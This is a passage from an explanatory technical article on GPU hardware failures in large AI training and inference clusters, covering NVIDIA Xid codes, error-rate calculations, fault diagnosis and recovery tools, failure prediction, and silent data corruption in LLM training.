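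A cluster's management software can also make a small fault more disruptive. In *Containerized illegal memory access requires restart of entire node*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer complains that each code 31 on a shared cluster required a restart of the whole server, though NVIDIA's guidance is to restart only the program. The cluster's maintainers blamed the software that assigns GPUs to programs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters, can respond to a fatal Xid code more narrowly. Its *GPU health checking* describes marking only the affected GPU so that the scheduler gives it no new work.

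One fault can also produce many codes. NVIDIA's *XID Bursts* describes how Fleet Intelligence groups all the messages from a server into one incident, which ends when more than three minutes pass without a new message. Fleet Intelligence recommends an action based on the whole group, with separate advice for the data centre's staff and for the customer.

### Restart or reset after code 94

Two papers from 2026 prescribe different responses to code 94. Lablup, which ran a training cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, classifies it as a fault that needs only a program restart. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA on its inference-serving software Dynamo, prescribe resetting the affected GPUs in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*.

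NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* recommends both restarting the program immediately and resetting the GPU when convenient. Other programs can use the GPU until the reset because the driver has taken the bad page out of use. The reset then replaces the bad row with the spare. Lablup also describes the error as "auto-corrected", which is misleading because ECC could not correct the data and the driver had to stop the program.

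The two papers differ because they reuse different things after a failure. Lablup restarts a training job from its last checkpoint, a copy of the model saved on disk, so the job loads fresh data into GPU memory. Dynamo's faster method leaves the model's parameters in GPU memory when the serving program crashes. A replacement program connects to them and is ready in under seven seconds, 13 to 29 times faster than an ordinary restart. But if the bad memory cell holds part of the parameters, the replacement would read it too, so Saereesitthipitak and colleagues don't reuse memory contents after codes 48, 94 or 95.

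NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* tells operators to look first for a rule that matches the combination of codes and the message details, and to use the entry for a single code only if no rule matches. The current catalogue distinguishes restarting a program from resetting a GPU, and it lists immediate recovery separately from later investigation. In some cases, it refers the operator to an accompanying code 154, which contains the driver's recommendation. According to NVIDIA's *Error Recovery and Response Flags*, the driver can recommend doing nothing, resetting the GPU, rebooting the server, or first letting running work finish.

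Resetting a GPU is more disruptive than restarting a program because every program using the GPU, including monitoring tools, has to stop first. A customer in a virtual machine may not have permission to reset the GPU and may have to restart the whole virtual machine instead. After code 94, an operator running one large training job could reset the GPU before restarting the job, since the job has already stopped. An operator with several customers on one GPU has more reason to wait.

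Code 94 doesn't always indicate a memory error, even though NVIDIA calls it a "contained ECC error". In *XID 94 "Contained: SM"*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports that six of the eight H200 GPUs in a server logged the code within one second, just after a series of NVLink errors. The messages mentioned an SM instead of memory, and every memory error and remapping counter stayed at zero. The user suspected a software problem, partly because a second server running the same workload had also logged code 94. *Xid Errors* lists memory errors as only one possible cause of the code, so an operator should check the memory counters before asking for a replacement GPU.

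### Calculating an error rate

To compare GPUs or clusters, an operator needs an error rate, which is the number of events divided by the time over which they could have happened:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{events}}{\text{GPU-hours}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time between failures} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours}}{\text{events}}$$

Lablup recorded 17 failures on 504 GPUs in 55 days. Over those 665,280 GPU-hours (504 × 55 × 24), the rate was about 2.6 failures per 100,000 GPU-hours. The mean time between failures was about 39,000 GPU-hours, which is four and a half years for one GPU but a little over three days for the whole cluster. The four-and-a-half-year figure is an average under these conditions and doesn't predict how long any particular GPU will last.

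Even this rate is approximate. With only 17 events, the count could easily have been 13 or 21 by chance. The 504 GPUs also include 24 in spare servers, so the calculation uses installed hours rather than hours in use. If the spares were mostly idle, the rate per hour of use was higher.

Small counts make comparisons between clusters especially uncertain. Lablup recorded two failures with code 94, or one per 333,000 GPU-hours. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues recorded one such failure in 18 weeks on 918 GPUs, or one per 2.8 million GPU-hours. Lablup's rate is about eight times the other, but even if both clusters had the same underlying rate, Lablup's would have at least two of the three failures about 10% of the time. The clusters also ran different workloads, and one included 135 GPUs of another model.

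The failure rate also depends on which events are counted. Over the same 18 weeks, the Dynamo cluster had 5,762 restarts of serving programs, or one per 480 GPU-hours. It had only three episodes in which a GPU hung or logged a contained memory error, or one per 925,000 GPU-hours. Counting lines in the system log would give another rate, since the H200 server logged dozens of lines for what was probably one incident.

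A GPU with a lower error rate can have a higher raw error count because it has run for longer. For example, a GPU with 40 corrected memory errors after 8,000 hours of use has four times as many errors as one with 10 after 500 hours, but its rate is 5 per 1,000 hours, compared with 20 for the other.

Workload also affects the error count. ECC checks data when the hardware reads it, so an error in memory that nothing reads can go undetected. A GPU running a memory-intensive job may record more errors than an idle GPU with the same number of weak cells. A fair comparison requires GPUs that have run similar jobs for similar periods.

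Counter resets can make an unreliable GPU look healthy. The count of errors since the driver last loaded returns to zero at every reboot, including a reboot after a serious error, so a server that reboots each night never shows more than a day's errors. Operators can avoid this by subtracting the GPU's lifetime count at the start of a period from its lifetime count at the end. They should match the readings by the GPU's unique identifier, not its slot in the server, because a replacement GPU has its own lifetime count.

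The counters can also be wrong. A Korean-language support notice from Dell shows an H100 with 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors in its on-chip memory. That number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the highest value a 64-bit counter can hold, and it can result from software subtracting one from zero. Dell attributes it to a miscalculation that a driver update fixes. A monitoring program should reject such values before calculating error rates.

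### What AMD, AWS and Google report

Xid codes are specific to NVIDIA. AMD's driver counts corrected and uncorrectable errors separately for different parts of the chip, including the memory and the links between GPUs. It also counts "deferred" errors, in which the hardware has found bad data that no program has used yet. AMD's command-line tool, amd-smi, prints these counts, a count of PCIe resends, and a list of the memory pages that the driver has retired. Descriptions of faults appear as text in the host's system log.

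AWS's neuron-monitor tool reports corrected and uncorrected errors in a Trainium chip's memory. It also counts failed runs by type, such as numerical, hardware and supporting software errors.

Google operates and repairs its own TPUs, so cloud customers see less of the underlying hardware. They mostly learn of faults from failed jobs, messages from the TPU software, and notices that a machine went down for maintenance or a host error.

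These records differ too much for a company that uses several makers' chips to compare raw error counts. It would do better to compare the number of jobs interrupted by hardware faults per accelerator-hour, defining an interruption the same way for every chip.

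## Using the records to explain failures

When one part fails, the whole training job stops, so the alarm rarely shows which part is faulty. Fault codes alone don't always identify it, so engineers combine them with temperatures, link errors, each server's history and, increasingly, records of the data that GPUs send one another.

### One failure from alarm to repair

On 20 October 2025, a training job stopped after almost 158 hours on the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup studied. The job used 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, so a fault in one of them left all 480 of their GPUs idle.

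An engineer first looks for the server that behaved differently from the rest. Monitoring software on this cluster took readings every 30 seconds. A typical server handled about 300,000 interrupts, or signals from devices that need the host processor's attention, per reading. On server gpu071, the number dropped to between 70,000 and 100,000, and the number of active processes fell to zero. A GPU had stopped sending signals, and the training program on that server had ended.

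The driver on gpu071 logged code 145, an NVLink fault, and code 79, which means it could no longer reach a GPU over PCIe. These codes have several possible causes, including a fault in the GPU itself, a loose connector or a fault in the chips that relay PCIe signals.

Readings from the hours before the failure can help separate these causes. An unusually hot GPU would suggest a cooling problem, and rising link errors would suggest a poor connection. Often the readings show no such trend. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines five incidents at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, in which GPUs became unreachable in the same way. Temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no warning, and the clearest sign was that the GPUs' readings disappeared. The archived readings were ten minutes apart, so they could have missed a brief warning.

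The engineer then decides whether to restart the program, reset the GPU, reboot the server or replace hardware. Rebooting, the usual response to code 79, is reasonable after a first failure. But gpu071 failed again with the same two codes on 9 November, and with code 119 on 29 November. Three failures in 40 days are a good reason to keep the server out of use until somebody has found and replaced the faulty part.

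An operator needs to test a suspect server before it rejoins a job, but short tests can miss faults. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defective GPU at ByteDance that froze an entire job without an error message. Engineers ran various standard tests, but the fault didn't reappear until they had trained GPT-2, a small language model, on several machines for more than six hours. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) explains that a general health test runs a different program under different conditions from those that triggered the failure. Adding more quick tests may not help much. The Göttingen centre runs a small GPU program as part of its half-hourly health check, and its staff can't recall the program ever catching a fault that nvidia-smi missed. A good final test would run real training for several hours and compare the server's speed and results with those of healthy servers.

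### What stops large training jobs

The best-known failure counts come from Meta's training of Llama 3. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, which summarises *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and HBM caused another 72. The article gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

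*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer count from Meta, for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in exchanges between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
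| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the core of the operating system | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| On-chip GPU memory | 8 | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
| Host memory | 2 | 0.3% |
| Server cooling | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPU thermal interface and sensor | 1 | 0.2% |

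Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The rows that clearly describe hardware faults add up to only about 65%, so the 78% presumably includes some of the timeouts, reboots and operating-system faults. Faulty GPU computation fell from the top cause to fourth after Meta addressed particular types of failure and began isolating malfunctioning GPUs faster. PCIe problems were negligible in the previous version of the job, which shows how quickly the mix of causes can change.

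Only three of the 678 interruptions came from cooling or from a GPU's thermal parts. Heat therefore rarely caused interruptions directly on this cluster, although the table can't show whether it contributed to any of the memory faults.

Lablup's 17 failures had a different mix from Meta's. Five were NVLink errors, two were memory errors, and in two others a GPU became unreachable. One GPU's control processor stopped responding to the driver, and two servers became unreachable. The other five included servers that had only slowed down. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance.

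Counts can also differ because companies classify failures differently. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs. Only 0.3% were GPU memory errors, while 36% were "CUDA errors" (errors from NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs). ByteDance grouped incidents by symptom, whereas most of Meta's categories are causes. A bad memory chip could therefore count as a CUDA error at ByteDance and as a memory failure at Meta.

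### From one cluster to a larger one

Llama 3's interruption count gives a rate that can be applied to larger clusters:

$$\frac{54 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{419} \approx 3.1 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad 3.1 \text{ hours} \times 16{,}384 \text{ GPUs} \approx 51{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. This assumes each GPU adds the same risk regardless of cluster size.

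Meta's later figures cast doubt on that assumption. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which is one per 83,000 GPU-hours with eight GPUs per server. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate an interruption every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. They don't explain the difference. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may account for part of the gap.

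The gap matters because each recovery takes time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. If every restart takes the full ten minutes, a failure every 18 minutes leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time, compared with 80% for a failure every 50 minutes.

### Why hardware readings often miss the culprit

NCCL, NVIDIA's software library for exchanging data between GPUs, splits the data into small chunks and passes them around a group of GPUs, often in a ring. If GPU 1 stops sending, GPU 2 has nothing to pass to GPU 3, and GPU 3 has nothing to pass to GPU 4. Soon the whole group is waiting, along with every other group that needs its results.

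Deng and colleagues found that such a stall can spread across a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. Telemetry sampled every 5 or 30 seconds is too slow to show which GPU stopped first. By the next reading, power and tensor activity have fallen everywhere, though NVML's utilisation figure may still be near 100%.

The alarm may also come late. Training software usually has a watchdog, a timer that reports a failure if an exchange takes too long. *CCL-D* (2026), which reports 91 interruptions in three months on a 1,000-GPU cluster, notes that PyTorch's watchdog waits 30 minutes and then gives no information about the cause. Wang adds that the first GPU to report the timeout may be healthy.

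Engineers can easily blame the wrong component for a failure. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a study of Meta's clusters, attributes a failed job to a fault detected within the ten minutes before the job ended or the five minutes after. This rule is practical for counting thousands of failures, but a fault in that window could be a coincidence or a result of the job's failure. The study warns against blaming the network for a timeout when the real cause is a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another forever. Meta (2025) also lists misattributed failures among the problems of complex networks.

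Even a clear symptom can have several causes. An illegal memory access, for example, usually produces code 31. Wan and colleagues traced 62 of these errors in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Program code caused 41, and hardware or the software that runs the cluster caused the other 21. Of 26 stalled jobs, 21 had an infrastructure cause and five had a fault in the user's code. An operator who always restarted the program after code 31 would sometimes put it back on a faulty GPU.

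Slow jobs are harder to explain than stopped ones, because a slow GPU may never log an error code. Operators of the 504-GPU cluster had no record of the speed of each training step, so they noticed slow servers only by comparing runs. The cause may also lie outside the hardware. Lablup cites a study in which slow devices affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours, mostly because of uneven workloads and pauses in the software.

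On Lablup's cluster, a storage problem unrelated to the GPUs made a job on 60 servers take more than eight hours to start, although tests on two to four servers had gone smoothly. Each server's storage traffic looked normal. Engineers from five organisations compared logs from the training program, scheduler, network and storage system, and found that the servers were together sending a large number of small, scattered read requests. Reorganising the files and adjusting the storage system cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes.

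### Tracing communication between GPUs

Mycroft, a monitoring system at ByteDance, records the progress of data inside each exchange. For every network path, it counts the chunks the GPU has prepared, the chunks the network card has sent, and the chunks that have been delivered. It updates these counts about every 100 milliseconds during an exchange.

The three counts help locate the fault. If a GPU has prepared 100 chunks but its network card has sent only 60, the problem is probably in the card or at the receiving end. If all three counts have stopped at 60, the GPU has stopped supplying data. Mycroft also compares GPUs within a group to find the one that made the least progress.

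Mycroft monitors at most ten GPUs for signs of trouble, to limit the data it has to analyse. This is enough because a stall soon reaches them all. Mycroft starts a full search when a sampled GPU completes no exchanges, when its throughput halves, or when the time between exchanges doubles.

Deng and colleagues tested Mycroft on 32 A100s by causing seven kinds of fault, such as shutting down a network card and lowering a GPU's power limit. Mycroft identified the cause within 13 seconds each time. The researchers repeated two of the tests with NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems, whose traces looked the same for every GPU. Mycroft's recording lengthened a training step from 1,116 to 1,119 milliseconds, or about 0.3%.

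In production, Mycroft detected 90% of stalls within 15 seconds. It finished about 60% of its searches within 20 seconds and all within a minute. During November and December 2024, it detected 13,221 interruptions and produced a list of suspect GPUs for 1,253 of them. In 705 cases, it narrowed the problem to a single network path. These figures are good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of accuracy, because ByteDance didn't know the true cause of every failure and so couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate.

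Meta has better evidence of accuracy for a similar tool. When a job stalls, the tool follows the chain of exchanges waiting for one another to the last one, then identifies the GPUs holding it up. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 stalls in jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the server at fault in 97.8% of cases. In the rest, that server was on a short list of possible causes. Real faults may be more varied than deliberate ones, so the success rate in daily use could be lower.

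For a job that is slow but still running, Meta's tool adds up the time that each GPU spends in exchanges. The GPU causing the slowdown usually has the lowest total, because it arrives last, when the others are ready, and hardly has to wait.

Engineers can also compare how long GPUs take to do the same calculation. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs whose steps slowed from 4 seconds to more than 200. The job ran many copies of the model side by side, and the GPUs in two of those copies took far longer than their counterparts in the other copies. Removing the affected servers restored normal speed. Wang's SCOUT applies the same idea to stalls by looking for a GPU whose sequence of exchanges differs from the majority's. It runs its checks in a separate program on the host processor, so it keeps working when the training program freezes.

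Tracing can identify the GPU that is holding up a job without explaining what is wrong with it. In one of Mycroft's cases, one of four network paths took 75 milliseconds to finish an exchange, while the other three took 30. The trace led to a GPU that was slow to prepare its data, and the three normal paths made a network fault unlikely. Engineers still had to investigate why the GPU was slow. Mycroft also can't detect problems outside the exchanges, such as a program waiting for training data, so ByteDance combines it with a tool that shows which line of code each program has reached.

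### Getting a training job running again

An interrupted job loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to detect the fault, find the faulty machine and restart. Wan and colleagues report that at ByteDance, detecting a failure with a clear error message takes about one minute, and locating it takes another 2 to 15 minutes. One stalled job without such a message took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand.

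ByteDance therefore sometimes replaces machines without an exact diagnosis. If quick tests fail to identify the faulty one, its system removes a whole group of suspect machines and continues with spares that have already passed checks. Some of the removed machines are healthy, but thousands of other GPUs can resume training sooner. Over three months, one job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

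Recovery on the 504-GPU cluster was slower. Fault codes immediately identified the server and time of failure in only 10 of 21 cases. Across 23 abnormal endings, the job lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, or about 470 GPU-hours. Reloading the model and data took a median of 31 minutes.

Lablup compared manual restarts with automatic ones, which the software attempted after about ten minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours for four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones. Some manual recoveries took much longer because the failure happened at night or at a weekend, and the longest took 53 hours. Four automatic recoveries are too few for a reliable comparison, but automatic restarts have an obvious advantage when failures happen outside working hours.

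Lablup also makes a misleading comparison when it reports that automatic restarts succeeded 2.7 times as often as manual ones. Lablup counts a whole series of automatic retries as one attempt, but counts each manual attempt separately. The 12 automatic series included 61 retries, and four of the series succeeded. If each successful series restarted training only once, about 7% of automatic retries succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual attempts. One series failed after 30 attempts. Lablup reports that failed retries used 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of training time. But 35 hours is 2.7% of the 1,294 hours that the whole job ran, so the failed retries probably used closer to 17,000 GPU-hours across all its GPUs.

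Failure records can also help an operator decide how often to save checkpoints. Frequent saving takes time, but infrequent saving means more lost work after a failure. A standard formula gives the best interval:

$$T = \sqrt{2 \times \text{time to save} \times \text{mean time between failures}}$$

Saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds in the main phase of training, and the job failed every 56.2 hours on average, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. The developers saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. By the same calculation, saving every 45 minutes would have cut the time spent on saving and redoing lost work from 2.2% of training time to 1.3%.

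Larger clusters take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up NCCL's connections took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, while an ordinary step took about 20 seconds.

Meta divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause from ten minutes to three. Meta calculates that productive time would rise from 44% to 80%. The training steps during a recovery use less data, but there was no significant effect on the final model in experiments on 256 GPUs.

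### What an inference server can keep in memory

An inference server loses little work when it fails, because it can process interrupted requests again within seconds. Most of the delay comes from loading the model and preparing the serving program, which takes minutes. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues shorten this delay with a system that uses fault codes to decide whether the model's parameters can stay in GPU memory.

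| What happened | Codes | Parameters in memory | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program caused a fault, but the GPU is healthy | 13, 31, 43 | Keep | Restart the program |
| The GPU found memory errors that it couldn't correct | 48, 94, 95 | Discard | Reset the GPU and reload |
| The GPU stopped responding | 32, 79, 109, 119 | Discard | Reset the GPU, or reboot or repair the server |

Most failures of serving programs, such as running out of memory, produce no code. The lack of a code doesn't prove that the memory is intact, so the system reloads the parameters if there is any doubt.

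Parameters normally disappear from GPU memory when the program that loaded them crashes. In this design, a small separate program owns that memory, and the serving program can read the parameters but not change them. A standby copy of the serving program runs on the same GPUs and shares the same parameters, which uses an extra 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory per GPU. When the main copy crashes, the standby takes over, which took 4.6 to 6.2 seconds in tests with four models.

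Fast recovery matters most when the other servers are busy. In one experiment, two servers shared more traffic than either could handle alone, and the researchers stopped one. An ordinary restart took 148 seconds. The median wait for the first token of an answer rose from 1.3 to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed. With a standby, service resumed in 5.8 seconds and one request failed.

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues then estimated the benefit for NVIDIA's 918-GPU cluster, which lost 2,967 GPU-hours to 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks. The median restart took 3.5 minutes. In 4,443 of the restarts, the server returned on the same GPUs and its host logged no serious fault code that week. If recovery had taken seven seconds in those cases, the cluster would have saved 2,339 GPU-hours, or 79% of the total.

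That estimate depends on assumptions that the records can't confirm. A GPU that works after a restart may not have had intact memory when it crashed. The researchers also tested recovery by killing programs, not by causing GPU faults. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out many restarts because the cluster's telemetry kept only the latest fault code for each GPU. The researchers couldn't match a code to a particular restart, so they excluded every restart on a server with a serious code in the same week. A log with the time of every code would have let them judge more cases.

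The saving of 2,967 GPU-hours is also small, at about 0.1% of the cluster's installed GPU time over the 18 weeks. Faster recovery is probably more valuable because it prevents overloads and lets operators keep fewer spare GPUs.

### Predicting failures

If operators could predict a failure, they could save a checkpoint and move the job beforehand. Lablup searched for warning signs by comparing each failed server with the other 59 in the job, using 751 metrics. No single metric stood out across the ten failures it analysed. The strongest signals differed even between two NVLink failures on gpu071. Some signals were probably effects of the failure. After one memory error, storage requests took much longer, perhaps because the operating system was cleaning up after the crashed program.

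One GPU did show a clear trend. Over 55 days, it replaced 254 rows of memory after errors that ECC had corrected. The count began to climb steeply in late October and passed 200 within a week. The GPU logged no fault code, but the host stopped recognising it, and the operator replaced it on 17 November. Corrected errors normally need no action, but this case suggests that a rapid rise deserves attention. One GPU can't show how often such a rise leads to failure.

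*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* tests prediction more systematically. Its system, Falcon, compares each GPU with others on the same server and job, so that a change in workload doesn't look like a fault. It uses a separate model for each type of fault and raises an alarm only after several high-risk readings. The researchers trained Falcon on earlier records from ByteDance and tested it on later ones. They counted an alarm as correct if a repair ticket followed within 48 hours. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

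| Fault | Cases in the test | Predicted | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed memory-row replacement | 26 | 11 | 7 | 22 hours |
| Unknown power error | 10 | 7 | 25 | 36 hours |
| High temperature | 15 | 12 | 7 | 23 hours |
| Too many uncorrectable memory errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 17 hours |

Falcon predicted 32 of 57 faults and raised 40 false alarms. It did best on high temperature. A more sensitive system could catch more faults, but with more false alarms. One alternative in the study caught all six cases of uncorrectable memory errors but raised 121 false alarms.

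Lablup's figures give a rough idea of how many false alarms an operator can accept. A correct alarm lets the operator save a checkpoint before the failure, which avoids losing about an hour of work. A false alarm causes an unnecessary restart, which takes about half an hour. Alarms therefore save time overall if more than about a third are correct. Falcon's alarms for failed row replacements are well above that threshold, with 61% correct, but its alarms for power errors are below it, with 22% correct. The threshold would be lower if an early warning also saved hours of diagnosis, and higher if engineers had to inspect every suspect server.

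ByteDance used Falcon to predict failed row replacements on more than 10,000 GPUs, and set it to raise fewer, more reliable alarms. In one month, engineers confirmed 40 of Falcon's 50 alarms. After each alarm, ByteDance moved work off the server and ran diagnostics and stress tests. Servers with confirmed faults went for repair or back to the manufacturer, and the others returned to service or stayed under observation. ByteDance keeps its total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many Falcon missed.

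Bidollahkhani and colleagues tried to get earlier warnings by also checking the monitoring system itself, for example for missing readings. They let each detector flag 1% of the time periods it examined. The best detector using both kinds of data gave an average warning of 70 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the same method using GPU data alone. But these were warnings of unusual temperature patterns, which they used in place of labelled failures, so the result doesn't show that the detector can predict a breakdown. With a new period every ten minutes, the 1% limit also allows about 1.4 alarms per server per day, or around 1,400 a day for a cluster of 1,000 servers.

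## Wrong results that no error counter reports

Prediction systems such as Falcon look for readings that change before a GPU fails. But a GPU with a defective arithmetic circuit can run for months with normal readings and occasionally calculate a wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. The job continues using the wrong number, and the operator may find out days later or never.

### Why ECC misses it

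ECC detects data that changes while it is in memory. If an arithmetic circuit multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 57, the memory stores 57 with check bits that match it, so ECC detects no error. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, a study from Amazon, notes that hardware protection doesn't cover every part of an accelerator.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Their ECC counts, clock speeds, temperatures and performance counters looked the same as those of healthy GPUs. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% after about a year of use, so a GPU that passes an acceptance test may still prove defective later.

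The errors also depended on the calculation. One GPU multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs were within certain ranges. Four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication all gave correct results in 16-bit formats on their tensor cores but failed in at least one other format. 16-bit calculations, which AI training mostly uses, can also go wrong. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by another ByteDance team, describes a GPU in which one faulty matrix unit made errors on 16-bit inputs that the ordinary circuits beside it handled correctly.

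The two teams also disagree about whether memory can silently corrupt data. Zheng and colleagues rule this out because ECC protects memory, but Lei and colleagues report a case in which one bit of a number in HBM flipped between the forward and backward passes without triggering ECC. That case shows that a clean ECC count doesn't guarantee correct data, even in memory.

### One wrong value in a training step

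The harm from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's scale) and seven for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes a number by less than 1%. Flipping exponent bit *j*, counting from zero, from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

$$2^{2^{j}}$$

and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides by the same amount. Take a gradient of 0.001, a gradient being the number that tells the training program how to adjust a parameter. Flipping exponent bit 3 turns it into 0.256. Flipping bit 6 makes it practically zero, which does much less harm.

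If one GPU produces a wrong value in the forward pass, the error carries into the next layer's calculations and then into the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The backward pass uses the corrupted values to calculate gradients. The GPUs then average their gradients and update every copy of the model with the result. All the copies now contain the same error, so comparing them no longer reveals which GPU caused it.

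Averaging also shrinks most errors. If 1,000 copies of the model contribute gradients, an error of 1 in one copy's gradient becomes an error of 0.001 in the average. The exception is NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as subtracting infinity from infinity. An average that includes a NaN is also NaN.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which errors have lasting effects on training. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large but temporary jump in the loss. Normalisation steps, which rescale the models' intermediate values, reduced the errors, and later updates from correct data repaired much of the remaining damage.

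Errors in the queries and keys had the opposite pattern. The model uses these numbers to calculate how much weight each token gives to the others in attention. Softmax converts the results into weights between 0 and 1, so even a huge error produces weights that look normal. The loss hardly moved at first, but these errors left some of the largest differences at the end of training because the model had been learning from the wrong attention weights. A spike in the loss is therefore a poor measure of lasting harm. In the backward pass, the location of the error mattered much less.

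Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also saw NaNs, brief spikes and lasting changes to parameters. They limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful.

### Which faults harmed training in LLM-PRISM

Xia and colleagues studied temporary errors, but all the corruption that Lei and colleagues found in production came from GPUs with persistent defects, which could corrupt results again seconds or days later. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) tested how such a GPU affects training from the moment its defect appears.

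The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated the H100's circuits, fixed individual points in them at 0 or 1, and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They kept only the patterns that the chip's own protections would miss, then reproduced them in software while training GPT-2 models of 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 H100s, one of which had a simulated defect. Across 7,664 complete runs, they varied how often the defect caused an error, when it first appeared, which calculation it affected and which number format the model used.

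They measured the harm by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The fault-free model scored 28.54, and they counted a change of more than 1% as a real difference. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Number format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
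| BF16 (16-bit, wider range) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These percentages depend on the mix of faults the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a real defect would ruin a real run. The comparisons between faults are more useful:

- Defects that caused an error in 1% of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Damage appeared at 5% and above.
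- Defects that began early in training did more harm than later ones.
- Errors in the gradients of the parameters did little harm, because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them and the training program smooths gradients over many steps.
- Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to another, were the most dangerous. At comparable error rates, about 60% of those runs crashed.

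Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the runs that didn't crash had almost normal perplexity, but FP8 runs crashed two and a half times as often as FP16 runs. An operator might still prefer the crashes, since they are obvious and the job can restart from a checkpoint, whereas FP16 runs were more likely to finish with a worse model. When the defect caused an error at every step, the median FP16 run was almost normal, but the worst 5% had a perplexity of at least 192.

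The standard safeguard is to skip an update when the loss is NaN or infinite. This prevented many crashes, but some FP16 runs that survived still had perplexities several times the normal level. In other runs, the loss looked normal while the parameters drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free model. This drift doesn't necessarily make a model worse, but some of the larger models with near-normal perplexity scored lower on two language tests.

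The main uncertainty is how the results would change at larger scale. In a job with thousands of GPUs, averaging would dilute one GPU's errors more than it did with 16, although it wouldn't help with NaNs. A longer run also gives a defect more time to do harm. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues used defective machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. The faults in these machines were more realistic, but the researchers couldn't choose where or when an error occurred.

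### How often it happens

In *Gemini* (2023), Google estimated that silent corruption would affect training every week or two. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report attributes six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, or one every nine days. Two newer counts come from Salpekar and colleagues at Meta and from Lei and colleagues, who ran a detection system called AEGIS on ByteDance's training jobs.

| Source | Hardware | Events | GPU-hours per event |
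|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini*, 2023 | Google TPUs | One expected every week or two | Unknown |
| Llama 3 report, 2024 | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 6 interruptions | 3.5 million |
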